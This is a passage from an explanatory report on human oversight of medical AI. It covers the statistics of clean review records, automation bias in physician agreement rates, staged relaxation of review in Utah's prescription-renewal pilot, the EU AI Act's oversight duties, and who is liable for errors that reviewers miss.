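Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find nothing wrong. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an error occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases, the chance that it does not appear in a first stage of 250 cases is 0.999²⁵⁰, or 78%.

The formula also gives an upper limit on the error rate. If the rate were 1.2%, all 250 cases would be error-free only 5% of the time, so 1.2% is the upper 95% limit. This limit is one-sided because the only concern here is that the rate is too high. At an error rate of 1.2%, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 errors.

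| Cases reviewed with no errors | Highest error rate they leave plausible | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 55% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The first two rows match the first stages of the Nolla pilot and the other two. The third and fourth match the totals after the second stages. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of the middle column.

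These figures hold only if reviewers catch every error. If they catch 60%, the limit after 250 clean cases rises from 1.2% to 2%, and the chance of missing the 1-in-1,000 fault rises to 86%. A clinic therefore needs to measure its reviewers' catch rate with a planted-error test before it can interpret a clean record.

The average can also obscure how little evidence the test provides about some groups of patients. If 2% of Doctronic's patients take drugs that prevent blood clots, the first 250 will include about five of them. Five renewals without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 45%. Repeat customers weaken a test further if it counts requests, as Legion's does, because five requests from one person provide less information than one request from each of five people. Doctronic's co-founder says that many of its patients return immediately to renew a second or third drug.

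Legion's pass marks allow at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. If requests are independent, the chance of passing depends on the true agreement rate like this:

| True agreement rate | Chance of passing the first stage | Chance of passing the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | Under 1% |
| 98% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

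The second stage filters systems far better than the first, but by then the prescriptions have gone out. The state also needs to decide in advance what happens when a system fails a stage. If it could retake the first stage, a system with a true rate of 97% would have about an even chance of passing within five attempts.

When physicians review only a sample of renewals, as in the last stage, they find common faults quickly but rare ones slowly. If a company handles 2,000 renewals a month and physicians review 5% of them, they see 100. A fault that affects 1 in 1,000 renewals harms two patients a month, and the sample has only about a 10% chance of including one of them. The physicians would need seven months to have a better than even chance of seeing the fault, and by then it would have affected 14 patients. They would find serious faults sooner, with the same effort, if they reviewed more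 renewals of risky drugs and fewer of safe ones.

A clean record also applies only to the version of the software that produced it. Doctronic's other co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found some of its escalations too cautious. The extra approvals would all be borderline cases that the AI used to send to a physician, so the earlier agreement rate would not cover them. After such a change, the count should start again, at least for the affected cases.

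Radiotherapy departments have a harder problem because they treat fewer patients. A department that makes 1,000 plans a year would need three years without an error to rule out an error rate above 0.1%, and the software might change several times in that time. Hospitals can pool their results, but a fault that depends on one hospital's scanner or naming rules could go unnoticed in the combined results.

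### Why agreement can overstate safety

An agreement rate depends on how physicians review as well as on how accurate the software is. Suppose an AI recommends 1,000 renewals and 30 are wrong. Physicians who decide before seeing the AI's answer object to 24 of the 30, so they agree with 97.6% of the recommendations. Physicians who see the AI's answer first are more inclined to go along with it and object to only 12, so they agree with 98.8%. Under a 98% pass mark, the same software fails when reviewed by the physicians who catch more errors and passes when reviewed by the others.

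Doctronic's physicians review decisions that the AI has already made, so its published agreement rate could be too high. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, raised automation bias in a June letter to the board. It argued that agreement alone does not show that an AI is safe to work unsupervised, and asked for independent evidence first.

Reviewers may also agree with the AI because they depend on it for information. The 97% figure is the share of renewals that a physician found appropriate given what the AI had gathered. If the AI never asks a patient on a blood thinner about recent falls, it and the physician could agree on a renewal without knowing about a fall that would be cause for concern. Their agreement wouldn't show that the renewal was safe, just as the barcode's match with the wrong Septra order didn't show that the order was right.

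A better test would give some physicians the patient's full record and let them question the patient before they see the AI's recommendation. The company could do this for a random sample of cases. At ten minutes each, 250 cases would take about 42 hours. Physicians from outside the company should review some of the cases, because its own staff may be reluctant to find fault with the product.

### Harmless and dangerous disagreements

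Agreement rates also give every disagreement the same weight. An AI that disagreed with physicians on 20 of 1,000 renewals would fail Legion's 99% mark, even if each disagreement was a refusal to renew a hay fever tablet. An AI that disagreed on only two would pass, even if both times it renewed a blood thinner for someone who was bleeding.

Utah does consider how serious disagreements are. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, Doctronic rated its disagreements on a published scale, and none was worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Those are good signs, but Doctronic assigned the ratings itself, and a dangerous error that occurs once in 1,000 cases would probably not have happened yet in a group this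 small. An outside team that deliberately tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, which the state thinks are unlikely to harm typical users.

The state's May memo goes further and proposes different rules for the riskier drugs:

| Drug | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Take it off the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, to prevent clots | Ask about bleeding before every refill, require current blood tests, and have a physician see the patient at about 90 days and then twice a year |
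| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | Have a physician see the patient at 60 days and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days |

Reducing review separately for each group of drugs is better than moving all 190 drugs to the next stage together. Hay fever tablets could move to sample audits after a fairly short test, while blood thinners might always need case-by-case approval. Each group needs its own evidence and its own limit on serious errors, which should be much stricter than the limit on trivial ones.

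### Whether to keep a clinician in the loop

Companies and regulators often reassure the public that there is a "clinician in the loop", meaning that a professional takes part in each decision. Taking part does not ensure that the clinician can stop an error. To do that, they need the knowledge to recognise it, the time to look for it, the authority to object, and the ability to intervene before it causes harm.

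Each of these conditions has failed in a case described earlier. Court's physicists could have delayed a plan, but they did not have the request form that showed the margin someone had entered. Hart, the emergency nurse, knew the fluid could be dangerous but could not change the order. In Utah's second stage, a physician can still phone a patient and stop a drug, but cannot prevent the first dose. A clinic that can't meet all four conditions should not count the review as a safeguard.

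Even a capable reviewer can make a good system's results worse. Suppose an AI gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer catches half of those but also changes 2% of the correct answers to wrong ones, which adds about 20 new errors. The patients now face 30 errors instead of 20. If the AI had got 50 cases wrong, the same reviewer would have caught 25 and added 19, leaving 44, so the review would have helped. In general, review reduces the number of errors if

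e × h > (1 − e) × f

where e is the AI's error rate, h is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. As e falls, the left side shrinks and the right side grows. A reviewer who never improves will therefore eventually do more harm than good by this measure, even without becoming any less attentive.

One of Court's physicists flagged 14 of 16 correct margins, so f can be high. But flagging an answer is less harmful than changing it. Doctronic's second physician accepted most of the renewals that the first had questioned, so the only harm to those patients may have been a delay. The calculation also counts all errors equally. If each error the AI makes is ten times as harmful as one the reviewer adds, review lowers the total harm in the first example from 200 to 120.

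The alternative to constant review is a system that is safe enough without it. Much of the protection in Utah already works this way. The AI cannot prescribe controlled drugs or raise a dose, however persuasive the patient is, and these limits hold even when nobody is paying attention. A program that compares every radiotherapy margin with the protocol offers the same kind of protection. These safeguards are most dependable for dangers that the designers foresaw and could write as rules.

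The best argument for keeping review is that people sometimes notice problems nobody foresaw, as the specialists in the Turkish laboratory did with the drifting salt readings. Review also shows how well the system works, and a company that stops checking can learn this only from complaints. Auditing a sample keeps some of that benefit for a fraction of the work, so it is a reasonable replacement where errors are mild and a clinic can reverse them, but a poor one for radiotherapy plans.

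Delay can also harm patients. The state's memo cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting a prescription, but this is the company's own figure, and easier renewals would remove only some of those obstacles. The state acknowledged on its status page that it did not yet have strong evidence of any benefit. Until it does, the possible gains are a reason to continue the experiment but only weakly support moving through its stages faster.

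### The EU's rule on human oversight

In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 makes oversight a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the maker to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts. Where it is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

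- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves strangely
- stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 also requires the hospital or other organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

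The law does not require a person to approve every output. A hospital might satisfy it with exception review or sample audits if the risk is low enough and someone can step in. A signature on every case would not be enough if the people signing could not understand or override the system. The weakest requirement on the list is awareness of automation bias, because the research described earlier found that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias. A maker could formally meet this requirement with a warning in the manual.

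Under the EU AI Act, medical AI usually counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. That covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, including radiotherapy planning. The Act originally applied its high-risk duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to August 2028 at the latest, so hospitals and manufacturers should confirm the current date before making plans.

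### Who answers for an error the reviewer missed

When a reviewer misses an error, the reviewer, the employer and the software's maker may share the blame. A court will usually ask whether a reasonable clinician in the same position would have caught the error. A physician who approved an obviously dangerous dose without looking would have a weak defence, but one who had two minutes per case and no access to the patient's record would have a better one. In the second case, the patient's lawyers might pursue whoever designed the job that way.

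There are few legal precedents on liability for AI. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not worked out who is liable, mostly because nobody has asked them to. TechTarget reports that Mello has also criticised Doctronic's contract for being unclear about how the company is accountable when a prescribing error injures someone.

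Under the agreement, an injured patient keeps every legal remedy against Doctronic. But the state's licensing division has agreed not to act against a clinician who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and never deals with the patient directly. In the last stage, a patient could therefore receive a drug under the name of a clinician who never saw the case and whom the division would not discipline for it.

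Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's memo proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers its AI. By October the state had addressed liability in advance, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to use terms that exclude or limit its liability for harm caused by the AI's output.

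European law is also shifting some of the responsibility to makers. A revised directive treats software as a product. People injured by a defect in software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026 can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless, but they must still show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

Whoever has the power to prevent an error should be responsible for it. It is fair to hold physicians accountable for what they approve if they have the record, the time and the right to refuse. If a company decides that nobody will look at 90% of its renewals, it has taken over the physician's decision in those cases and should be responsible for the errors among them.
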